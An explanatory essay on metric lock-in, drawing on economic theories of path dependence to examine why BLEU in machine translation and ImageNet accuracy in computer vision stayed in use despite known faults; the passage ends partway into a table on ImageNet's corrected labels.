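# Metric lock-in in machine learning and chemical safety testing, and what it implies for AI biosecurity metrics

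## What it means for a measure to be locked in

Metric lock-in occurs when a measure stays in general use after its users have learned its faults and know of a better one. It can happen in machine learning, where researchers compare systems by their scores on shared tests, and in toxicology, where regulators compare chemicals by their effects on animals. Critics publish the faults and most people in the field agree with them, but new papers and safety dossiers still report the measure. BLEU, a formula for scoring machine translation, drew this kind of criticism for years, as did the LD50 test, which finds the dose of a chemical that kills half of a group of animals. It is harder to say whether WMDP, a multiple-choice test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, is also becoming locked in.

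A measure, or metric, is a procedure that turns the behaviour of a system or substance into a score for comparison or decision. The kind AI researchers use most is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most measures are proxies, which stand in for something people want to know but cannot measure directly, as a school exam stands in for what a pupil has learned. Validity is how well the score tracks the thing it stands for, so an exam that mostly rewards fast handwriting has low validity. A measure is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate those who differ, as when a whole class gets 98% on an exam.

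The default is the measure people report unless they have a reason to use another, and the one their readers or regulators expect. Displacement is the loss of that status. It can happen when the steward (the person or body that publishes the measure and can revise it) withdraws it, a rival replaces it, or the work it measured changes so that the measure no longer fits.

A measure is locked in when its users keep it as the default even though they know of a better alternative and have the means to use it, because each of them would lose more than they gained by switching alone. This differs from low validity, which is a property of the measure rather than of its users. A bad test isn't locked in if it has no rival, or if everybody drops it within a year.

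### Keyboards and the side of the road

Economists worked out most of the theory of lock-in by studying typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still used the QWERTY layout after the engineering reason for it had gone. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had arranged the keys by trial and error to stop the typebars from clashing. Within two decades there were rival machines without typebars, some with a layout that put the ten letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70% of English words, in the home row. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY as well.

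David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its inventors adapted from the start to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Three things then worked together. First, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and knowing a layout was worth more to a typist if offices owned the machines, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, each new QWERTY typist or machine made QWERTY cheaper for the next person, which is an economy of scale. Third, the investment in training was nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn a layout, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

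Measures can become locked in much as technologies do. A score means little without other scores to compare it with. Every paper or dossier that reports a measure adds a comparison, which gives the next author a reason to report it too, and re-scoring ten years of old results is expensive. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) extended his argument beyond machinery. He argued that shared history lets people form matching expectations without anyone directing them, and that the codes and information channels inside organisations resemble long-lived capital equipment. A default metric looks much like one of those codes.

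The economist Brian Arthur set out the general version of lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In the model, random early events can put the economy on a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change. An earlier draft, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the example of cars that arrive on an island all at once, with drivers free to use either side of the road. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, can help put one side far enough ahead that everyone adopts it. Nobody can predict which side will win, the winner need not be the better one, and a small bribe to a single driver will not change the result.

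Arthur also gave a numerical case in which everyone adopts the worse option, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the payoffs. Technique A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. B would match A after thirty adoptions and be well ahead after ninety, at 31 against 19. But nobody adopts B, because the first person to choose compares 10 with 4 and takes A, which makes A still more attractive to the second person, and so on. A crude score that anyone can compute in an afternoon has the same sort of early advantage over a careful one that becomes useful only after many groups have adopted it.

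### Why people who agree still don't move

Users may fail to switch even when all of them would gain from it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner suggested in 1985 that this happens because each user knows his own preferences but not the others'. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016) turned their model into a laboratory game in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, with numbers that make the logic easy to follow.

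In one experiment, two players start on an old platform, and each privately values a new one at between 0 and 10. If both stay, each gets 7. If both move, each gets their own value plus 2. If only one moves, that player gets just their value and the other gets 5. There are two rounds, and a move in the first is final. Any player whose value is above 5 would prefer that both move, but moving first is risky, and a player who reasons correctly does it only if their value is above 6. Two players with values of 5.5 would get 7.5 each by moving together, but each waits for the other and they get 7. When the experimenters halved the payoff for moving alone, the threshold for moving first rose to 7.3, which widened the range of players who want the change but won't start it.

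The subjects mostly behaved as the model predicts, except that they were more reluctant to lead. When somebody led, the other player usually followed. Letting players announce a preference beforehand, without committing to it, improved the results. Insuring leaders against failure and subsidising a joint move each made the results less efficient.

A gradual changeover is even harder on those who switch first. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that these early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else, which can produce what they call excess inertia.

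### When is inertia a failure?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the lock-in literature claims far too much. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) examined its favourite example and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the rival Dvorak layout of the 1930s. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak supposedly paid for itself within ten days. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe finding a copy of the Navy report at an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. The report was weak evidence because the Navy, which had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak and 18 on QWERTY, calculated the two groups' speeds differently. The adjustment to the starting speeds alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, the trial was run by August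 Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout.

That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful trial for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Puffert takes a middle position, which seems right. He cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, so typists did inherit a somewhat worse keyboard. But the claim that the losses from switching would outweigh the gains appears to stand.

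The keyboard matters less here than the standard Liebowitz and Margolis drew from it. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sort cases into three degrees:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists and does no harm. Someone parts his hair on the left as a boy and does so for life.
- **Second degree:** people chose sensibly given what they knew, and only later learned that another path was better. They may regret the choice, but they made no avoidable mistake.
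- **Third degree:** people knew of a better and feasible arrangement, the gain exceeded the cost of getting there, and they still didn't get it.

Only the third is a failure that somebody could have remedied. The effort of switching includes coordination, so if persuading everybody to switch would take more effort than the switch is worth, staying put is the right decision, however silly the result looks from outside.

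Margolis and Liebowitz also expect third-degree cases to be rare, because anyone who sees a better option can make money by getting others to adopt it. The owner of technique B in Arthur's example could sell at a loss to the first thirty buyers and recover the money from the next thousand. This argument is good for video recorders but weaker for measures, because the steward of a better benchmark may earn some citations but usually cannot charge later users, and so has no money to pay early ones. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and noted that less is known about other settings.

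Puffert recounts one case that comes close to the third degree. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. By one estimate, modern wagons under railway control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation, and the savings would not come until most of the fleet had been replaced. Nothing changed until the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War. Even this example is not conclusive, because nobody has worked out what it would have cost to change the rules sooner.

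In laboratory experiments, people sometimes escape a bad standard without help, but apparently minor features of the situation can decide whether they do. Hossain and Morgan ran sixty iterations of a platform competition, and their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009). Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with groups of four students and got much the same result. Then they raised a single payoff, one that no player receives when all four settle on the same platform. Standard theory treats such a change as irrelevant. In one version of the game, the better platform's share had stayed above 80% once play settled down, but after the change it was below 30% in the last ten periods. Giving the inferior platform a few rounds of monopoly at the start also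 made it harder to dislodge.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how all this applies to a measure. Suppose a user's payoff from reporting a measure equals its validity plus 0.6 times the share of other users who report the same one. The second term stands for the benefit of comparability. The old measure has validity 0.5 and the new one 0.8 (made-up numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic). If a share *p* of the others use the old measure, a user does better by staying with it when

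0.5 + 0.6*p* > 0.8 + 0.6(1 − *p*),

which works out to *p* > 0.75.

| Share of others on the old measure | Payoff from the old | Payoff from the new |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.40 |

When everyone uses the old measure, each user gets 1.1. If they all switched together, each would get 1.4, but a user who switches alone gets only 0.8. So nobody switches, even though every user is well informed and behaves sensibly.

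The table also illustrates Farrell and Saloner's point that early adopters bear the loss from a change. If slightly more than a quarter of the users switch together, the rest will benefit from following. But those who switch first get only about 0.95 at the start, less than the 1.1 they gave up, and they don't break even until half the field has joined them.

This kind of lock-in can also end without coordination. Suppose the old measure saturates, so that its scores become less informative and its validity falls from 0.5 towards zero. Once its validity is below 0.2, a user does better by switching to the new measure even if all their colleagues still report the old one, so the old measure stops being the default.

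Liebowitz and Margolis's objection can be represented as a switching cost, the amount each user must spend, in the same units, on new software, retraining and reaching agreement with the others. Before that cost, a joint move gains each user 0.3. If the cost is 0.4, staying with the old measure is the right choice and there is nothing to fix. If it is 0.1, each user would still gain from a joint move, so the field is locked in.

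### Three questions for each case

Real measures have no specified payoffs, so the test for lock-in has to be rougher. It consists of three questions about the period in which a measure persisted.

A fault counts as known only from the time the people using the measure learned of it. If they discovered it in the tenth year, that is no reason to blame anyone for using the measure during the first nine.

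A measure, however poor, is locked in only if a usable alternative was available. The alternative had to be more than a promising prototype. It had to do the same job without requiring more money or effort than users could manage, including the effort of getting others to accept its results.

The third question is whether the old measure still guided decisions, such as which paper to publish, which chemical to approve or which AI model to release. Authors sometimes keep reporting a number out of habit long after people have stopped acting on it, which does little harm. If the answer to all three questions is yes, there is a good case that the measure was locked in. A no to any of them usually suggests that the measure survived for some other reason or had already lost most of its influence.

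## BLEU in machine translation

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) scores a machine translation by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human translation of the same text. It was the default measure of translation quality for about twenty years. Critics had documented its main faults by 2006, and researchers later proposed dozens of alternatives.

Before BLEU, developers had to ask people to rate their system's output to find out whether a change had improved it. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, objected that these evaluations took weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily. The IBM team proposed paying for human translations of a test text once, then having a computer compare the output of every later version of the system with those translations. The comparison would be crude, but it would cost almost nothing, and the same output would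 always get the same score.

BLEU's developers tested it on five English translations of the same Chinese news stories, three by machines and two by people. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.99 when the raters spoke only English and 0.96 when they also spoke Chinese. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) These correlations are high, but five translations of very different quality are easy to rank. Later researchers used BLEU for the harder task of separating systems that were nearly equal.

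### How the score works

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. BLEU compares the *n*-grams in a machine's translation (the candidate) with those in a human translation (the reference). The precision, *p*ₙ, is the share of the candidate's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference, and BLEU uses it for runs of one to four words. Matching single words roughly indicate whether the content is right, and longer matches indicate whether the words are in a sensible order.

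The formula has two defences against cheating. Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the candidate is "the the the the the the". All six words occur in the reference, but the reference contains *the* only twice, so the program clips the count at two and the precision is 2/6. The other defence is a brevity penalty, BP, because a candidate that consisted only of "the cat" would otherwise have perfect precision. If *c* is the length of the candidate and *r* that of the reference, then

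BP = 1 if *c* ≥ *r*, and BP = e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* < *r*.

For "the cat", *c* is 2 and *r* is 6, so the penalty cuts the score to e^(−2), or about 14% of what it would have been. The full score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

It runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

The candidate "the cat is on the mat" shares with the reference five of its six words, three of its five two-word runs (*the cat*, *on the*, *the mat*) and one of its four three-word runs (*on the mat*), but none of its three four-word runs. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty. But a geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so the sentence scores 0 despite its close match to the reference. A version of BLEU that stops at two-word runs gives √(5/6 × 3/5), or 0.71.

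| Candidate | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Two-gram BLEU | Four-gram BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat is on the mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| the dog sat on the mat | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The second row has the wrong animal but scores much better, only because *dog* is nearer the start of the sentence than *is* and so breaks fewer of the long runs. The formula does not account for meaning, so a harmless change of wording lowers the score as much as a serious mistake in the same place.

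Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, so it would be unfair to judge it on one sentence. The program adds up the matches over hundreds of sentences before dividing, so zeros are rare and many of the accidents cancel out. For single sentences, software usually replaces a zero count with a small positive number, which is called smoothing. The design also allowed several references per sentence so that more wordings could match, but later researchers mostly used only one.

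### The evidence for and against BLEU

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They noted that BLEU constrains word order so loosely that a typical sentence has a vast number of rearrangements with the same score, most of them nonsense. They also examined a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation run by NIST, the US standards agency. Human judges ranked first an entry in which English speakers had edited machine output, but it came sixth on BLEU. With that entry included, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved and 0.2% of the variation in their fluency ratings.

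In another comparison, they had people rate Systran, a commercial system built from hand-written rules, and two statistical systems that learned from example translations. BLEU greatly underestimated Systran. The statistical systems tended to reproduce phrases from their training texts, which helps raise their BLEU scores because BLEU counts shared phrases. Callison-Burch and his co-authors still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to a single system or comparing systems of the same kind.

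The broadest review, Reiter's (2018) *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, reached a similar conclusion from 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations in 34 papers. Reiter found that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose translation systems during development, its original purpose, but not to test scientific hypotheses, judge individual texts or evaluate anything other than translation.

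The best defence of BLEU is that it detects large differences in quality, and some researchers still make this argument. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) acknowledges BLEU's limitations but describes it as effective at identifying poor translations and reliable in detecting substantial improvements. A developer whose score drops ten points overnight has probably broken something. But researchers were using BLEU for the harder task of showing that a new method beat the previous best by a point or less.

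Outliers, meaning systems far worse or better than the rest, created some of the apparent evidence that BLEU could rank systems of similar quality. In an invented example, raters give three good systems 80, 81 and 82, while BLEU gives them 32, 31 and 30. BLEU has the order backwards, so the correlation is −1. Adding one terrible system with a human rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 10 raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU still ranks every pair of good systems incorrectly.

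In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) looked for this effect in data from WMT, an annual conference at which teams translate the same texts and people rate the results. They found that conclusions about a metric depended heavily on which systems were in the sample, and that outliers often made researchers too confident in the metric.

Using more recent WMT data, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a BLEU difference of 3.0 points gives 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. A difference of about 0.9 points gives the same confidence only that the BLEU difference isn't due to chance in which sentences were chosen. Researchers had informally used a threshold of 0.5 points.

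### Why researchers went on using it

The best record of how researchers used BLEU is *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021), a survey of 769 papers published at major language-processing conferences between 2010 and 2020. It found that 98.8% of the papers reported BLEU, and 74.3% judged translation quality by BLEU alone, with no other metric or human ratings. The latter share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020, so reliance on BLEU alone was growing even as criticism of it accumulated.

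Marie and colleagues counted at least 108 new metrics from the same decade that their inventors claimed were better than BLEU. Other researchers at these conferences never used 89% of them, and only two appeared in more than two papers.

One of those two, chrF, works much like BLEU but compares runs of characters instead of words. It is free, and its scores don't depend on how the software splits a sentence into words. Marie and colleagues used it to re-score the Japanese–English entries from WMT's 2020 contest. A system called NiuTrans led on BLEU by 1.1 points, which most papers would have treated as proof that it was better. On chrF, a system from Tohoku University and its partners was very slightly ahead, and the human raters also ranked that system first.

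Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers ignored the new metrics because they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones and felt that a difference in BLEU was easier to interpret than a difference in an unfamiliar metric. These are the benefits of comparability in the earlier worked example. Reviewers also added pressure. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported scores on METEOR, an older alternative, but not on BLEU.

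Authors could also save money when comparing their work with an earlier system by copying its BLEU score from the published paper instead of rebuilding the system. Hardly any papers did this before 2015, but nearly 40% of those from 2019 and 2020 did.

Much of this comparability was false, because BLEU depends on how the software prepares the text. When Marie and colleagues converted one system's output and the references to lower case, its score rose from 25.5 to 26.9. Splitting the text into words more aggressively and standardising the punctuation raised it to 27.8. This gain of 2.3 points, with no change to the translation, is larger than many of the improvements reported in papers. In another experiment, they replaced one sentence of the output with a single word repeated ten thousand times, and the score fell by 6.8 points.

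SacreBLEU, a free program that Matt Post released in 2018, standardizes these settings and prints a code that records them. It made BLEU scores more trustworthy, but it probably also made it easier for researchers to keep using BLEU. Statistical tests would have caught many of the flukes, but their use peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

Developers had also come to use BLEU to build translation systems. In 2003 Franz Och published a method for adjusting a statistical system's settings to maximise its score on a chosen metric, and the usual choice was BLEU. Developers then used BLEU again to decide which versions to keep. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this selection makes BLEU look better than it should when researchers later check it against human ratings.

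Suppose a company tries 100 changes to its translation system, and 70 of them improve its translations. BLEU rises for 50 of those 70 and for 10 of the 30 useless changes, so it is right 70% of the time. The company pays raters to check only the 60 versions with higher BLEU, and they confirm that 50 are better. BLEU now appears to be right 83% of the time. Raters never see the 20 improvements it missed, so nobody finds out about them.

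### From BLEU to learned metrics

The replacement for BLEU came out of an annual contest at WMT, which since 2008 has invited researchers to submit metrics as well as translation systems. The organisers collect new human ratings of that year's translations and rank the metrics by how well they agree with the raters. They include BLEU as one of the baselines. A new metric could therefore win without agreeing with BLEU. Toxicologists, by contrast, had to argue for years before they could judge new skin allergy tests against human outcomes instead of the older animal test.

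The contest's results depend on the quality of its ratings, and for years many of these came from crowd workers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rate the output of the best 2020 systems in two language pairs. The translators could see whole documents and used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error and its severity. In WMT's version, a minor error generally carries a penalty of one point and a major error five.

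The experts' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers'. The experts clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and some automatic metrics matched the experts' judgments better than the crowd workers did. So part of the earlier evidence about metrics, both for and against BLEU, was based on unreliable ratings.

By then a new kind of metric, COMET, was available to succeed BLEU. Researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced it in 2020. COMET starts from a neural network already trained on text in about a hundred languages. The network turns the original sentence, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and COMET uses these to predict the score a person would give. Unbabel trained it on the human ratings from earlier WMT contests, which had also produced the evidence against BLEU.

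Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft tested COMET and BLEU against 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems, a larger scale than any earlier comparison. COMET's ranking of two systems matched the raters' about 83% of the time and BLEU's about 75%, even though developers had often used BLEU to choose the systems. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad decisions about which models to release.

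Freitag, Rei and colleagues subtitled their report on WMT's 2022 metrics contest "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". The subtitle was unusually blunt for a paper of this kind, and it came from the body that ran the field's main evaluations. WMT did not own BLEU and couldn't withdraw it, but its advice gave authors who dropped BLEU something to cite if a reviewer complained.

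Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) ran an independent check without human ratings in *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*. They fed the same sentences to Google Translate every week for six years, in twelve language directions. They assumed that later versions were better, since companies usually test changes on people before releasing them. For pairs of versions less than a year apart, they checked which one each metric scored higher.

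The 2022 version of COMET gave the newer translation the higher score in 73.9% of pairs, compared with 71.4% for chrF and 68.2% for BLEU. The gap was widest for translation into German, where COMET scored 76.4% and BLEU 56.3%, not far above guessing. But for translation into English, BLEU did better than COMET, with 71.7% to 66.6%. If some of Google's updates made its translations worse, these figures understate how accurate all the metrics are.

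### How long was BLEU locked in?

Researchers knew of BLEU's faults from 2006, but it still guided decisions about publication and release until at least 2020. It is less clear when a better alternative became available. chrF arrived in 2015 and took no more effort to use than BLEU, so ignoring it looks like lock-in, but the gain from switching would have been small. In the Microsoft data, chrF agreed with raters on only about one percentage point more of the pairs than BLEU did. Liebowitz and Margolis count inertia as a failure only if the gain from switching exceeds the cost, and by that standard the case against BLEU before 2020 is fairly weak. Leaving out human ratings and statistical tests was the worse habit in those years, and switching to chrF would not have fixed it.

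The case for lock-in is much stronger after COMET became available, because COMET was clearly more accurate and free to download, yet papers kept reporting BLEU as before. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2025) examined 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found BLEU in 341 of them (98.8%), the same share as in the previous decade.

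These figures count papers that report BLEU, not papers that depend on it, so they include papers that give COMET first and add BLEU for older readers. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* says that virtually all papers used BLEU as their primary metric "until recently", which suggests that BLEU is still reported but is no longer the primary metric. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of interpreting, still calls it the most widely used metric. I think the evidence best fits a short and fairly clear period of lock-in after 2020, followed by a long period of reporting BLEU out of habit.

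For many languages, BLEU was never locked in, because there was no better metric to switch to. Cavalin and colleagues note that learned metrics cover at best a few hundred languages, while almost 7,000 lack enough data even to train a translation system. They prefer fixing BLEU to replacing it. The standard calculation pools matches over a whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight. Averaging the scores of individual sentences agreed much better with human judgements. Only 10 of the 345 papers had stated which calculation they used.

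### How the replacements fail

In WMT's 2025 contest, BLEU scored 0.770 and the 2022 version of COMET scored 0.709, a result that the 2022 report would not have led readers to expect. Lavie and colleagues compared metrics on how well they ranked whole translation systems, using a score called soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of systems, it measures how closely the confidence that one is better, based on the metric's scores, matches the confidence based on human ratings.

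| Metric | Ranking systems, all entries | Ranking systems, without those likely tuned to metrics | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Control that sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

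The second column of figures gives part of the explanation. Some teams had tuned their translation systems to score well on learned metrics. Developers can have a system produce many translations of a passage and submit the one with the highest predicted score, or they can reward high scores during training. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that choose their output by predicted score, and said that the human ranking would supersede it.

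To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET rose to 0.770, level with BLEU. BLEU barely moved, probably because hardly anyone still optimises for it, though it was the usual target twenty years earlier. Some of its apparent recovery therefore comes from developers no longer targeting it, and would presumably vanish if they started again.

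Tuning doesn't explain everything, since COMET only tied. The 2025 texts were long, deliberately difficult passages, and they covered languages that were rare in the learned metrics' training data. Lavie and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result. It may be specific to that year's test, and it isn't a reason to go back to BLEU, because chrF is as easy to compute and beat BLEU in every column.

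COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that works without a reference translation, did worst of the metrics in the table. Its score of 0.526 was barely above that of the control, which never saw the translations. One team entered the same language model as both a translator and a judge, so it judged its own translations along with everyone else's. The model scored 0.466.

Large language models given a simple instruction to grade translations were the best at judging whole systems, but they were worse than BLEU at ranking different translations of the same passage. They were better at spotting severe failures, such as translations in the wrong language, dialect or script. Some systems, for example, wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic.

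Lavie and colleagues tested whether each metric could pick out the translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They scored each metric by F1, which is high only if the metric catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, COMET 42% and BLEU 18%. The automatic filter used to choose which systems people would rate had let these bad translations through.

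The following year, WMT26 (2026) announced that people would evaluate all the submitted systems except obviously bad outliers, and that the organisers would no longer use automatic scores to decide which systems to drop. For the contest between metrics, WMT26 (2026) again used human ratings as the standard and invited researchers to submit "challenge sets", collections of examples designed to make the metrics fail.

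It also replaced references that translators had written from scratch with corrected machine translations or synthetic references, which may put BLEU at a disadvantage. In 2025, BLEU's agreement with raters was 0.15 lower for languages with weak references than for those with the best ones, whereas several language models that worked without references did better on the languages with weak references.

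Machine Translate's *WMT26* reproduces the conference programme, which includes a paper on correcting COMET's bias between Indian scripts and another on metrics that cannot assess some text because their software deletes it before scoring. The programme also lists a team that used COMET to decide how to compress a translation model, so developers are still using COMET to build systems that others will evaluate with it.

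Human ratings avoid these problems but remain slow and expensive, as they were when IBM's researchers set out to replace them. WMT26 removed English–Korean from its official languages in July because it could not obtain human ratings for it.

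## ImageNet accuracy in computer vision

ImageNet accuracy is the percentage of photographs that a computer vision system labels the same way as ImageNet's annotators. It became the standard score for image classifiers after 2012. Researchers still report it more often than any other score, although they have known for years that many of the labels are wrong. It has proved more reliable than BLEU, because models mostly kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt the test or corrected its labels.

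ImageNet is a database of photographs arranged by WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and by August 2014 it held 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories, which since 2012 have included 120 breeds of dog.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the contest's dataset. They searched the internet for each category's name in several languages, then paid crowd workers to say whether each picture showed the category. They kept a picture if enough workers agreed that it did. Since 2012 the dataset has had about 1.28 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers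 kept secret. The organisers checked 1,500 of the test pictures themselves and found five errors.

Later researchers found many more labeling errors, partly because they compared possible labels for each image, while the original workers judged one proposed label at a time. Someone shown a school bus with the label "passenger car" may accept it, but would pick "school bus" if offered both.

Each picture also has only one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". A model that answers "apple" is marked wrong, even though the picture contains an apple. The contest therefore allowed five guesses and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label. This measure is called top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. Papers now mostly report top-1 accuracy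 on the 50,000 validation pictures, whose labels are public.

### The 2012 result

The first two winners described pictures with hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges, and trained a fairly simple classifier on those features. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters that learned its own features. It cut the lowest top-5 error from 26% to 16%. A year later the vast majority of entrants used the same kind of network.

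Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, give the winning error and the number of entries for every year:

| Year | Lowest top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28% | 35 |
| 2011 | 26% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16% | 29 |
| 2013 | 12% | 81 |
| 2014 | 7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

By the end of the contest, top-5 accuracy was close to saturated, but top-1 accuracy was not. One of the best models of 2018 scored 96% on top-5 but only 83% on top-1, so researchers could keep reporting top-1 improvements on the same images after top-5 scores could barely rise further.

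### A rebuilt test

For years researchers had used the same 50,000 validation images both to choose between model designs and to report results. Their models might therefore have become better at classifying those images than new ones.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this by making a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They collected pictures from about the same years as the originals on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and gave crowd workers nearly the same task. They then ran dozens of published models on both the original and new test sets.

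Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order hardly changed. The original leader came third, the model in fourth place came first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

By this formula, models that score 70% and 80% on the old pictures score 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so a lead of 10 points grows to about 11. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if tuning to the old pictures had inflated the scores, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from.

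Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder. For each picture, they had recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed its category, and they used these shares to assemble two more test sets from the same pool. Models averaged 2.1 points above their original accuracy on the pictures that workers agreed on most, 3.2 points below it on pictures that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 11.8 points below it on the main set, which matched the agreement rates of the original pictures. The labels were correct in all three sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks since AlexNet. A figure such as 83% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will be right on other photographs.

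The matching also had a flaw. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure a picture's agreement rate exactly. With ten or so workers per picture, some difficult pictures get a high rate by luck, so a set that appears to match the original can still be harder. This accounts for part of the drop, but it doesn't weaken the finding about the ranking, since all the models were tested on the same pictures.

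### Corrected labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the old validation pictures and replaced the labels. They had six models propose labels for each picture. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it, which left 24,889 pictures to review. Five raters saw each of these with up to eight possible labels side by side and could approve more than one. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team dropped the other 3,163, which were left with no label.

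A model's ReaL accuracy (short for "reassessed labels") is the share of pictures for which its first guess is among the approved labels.

| Model | Accuracy on the original labels | ReaL accuracy |
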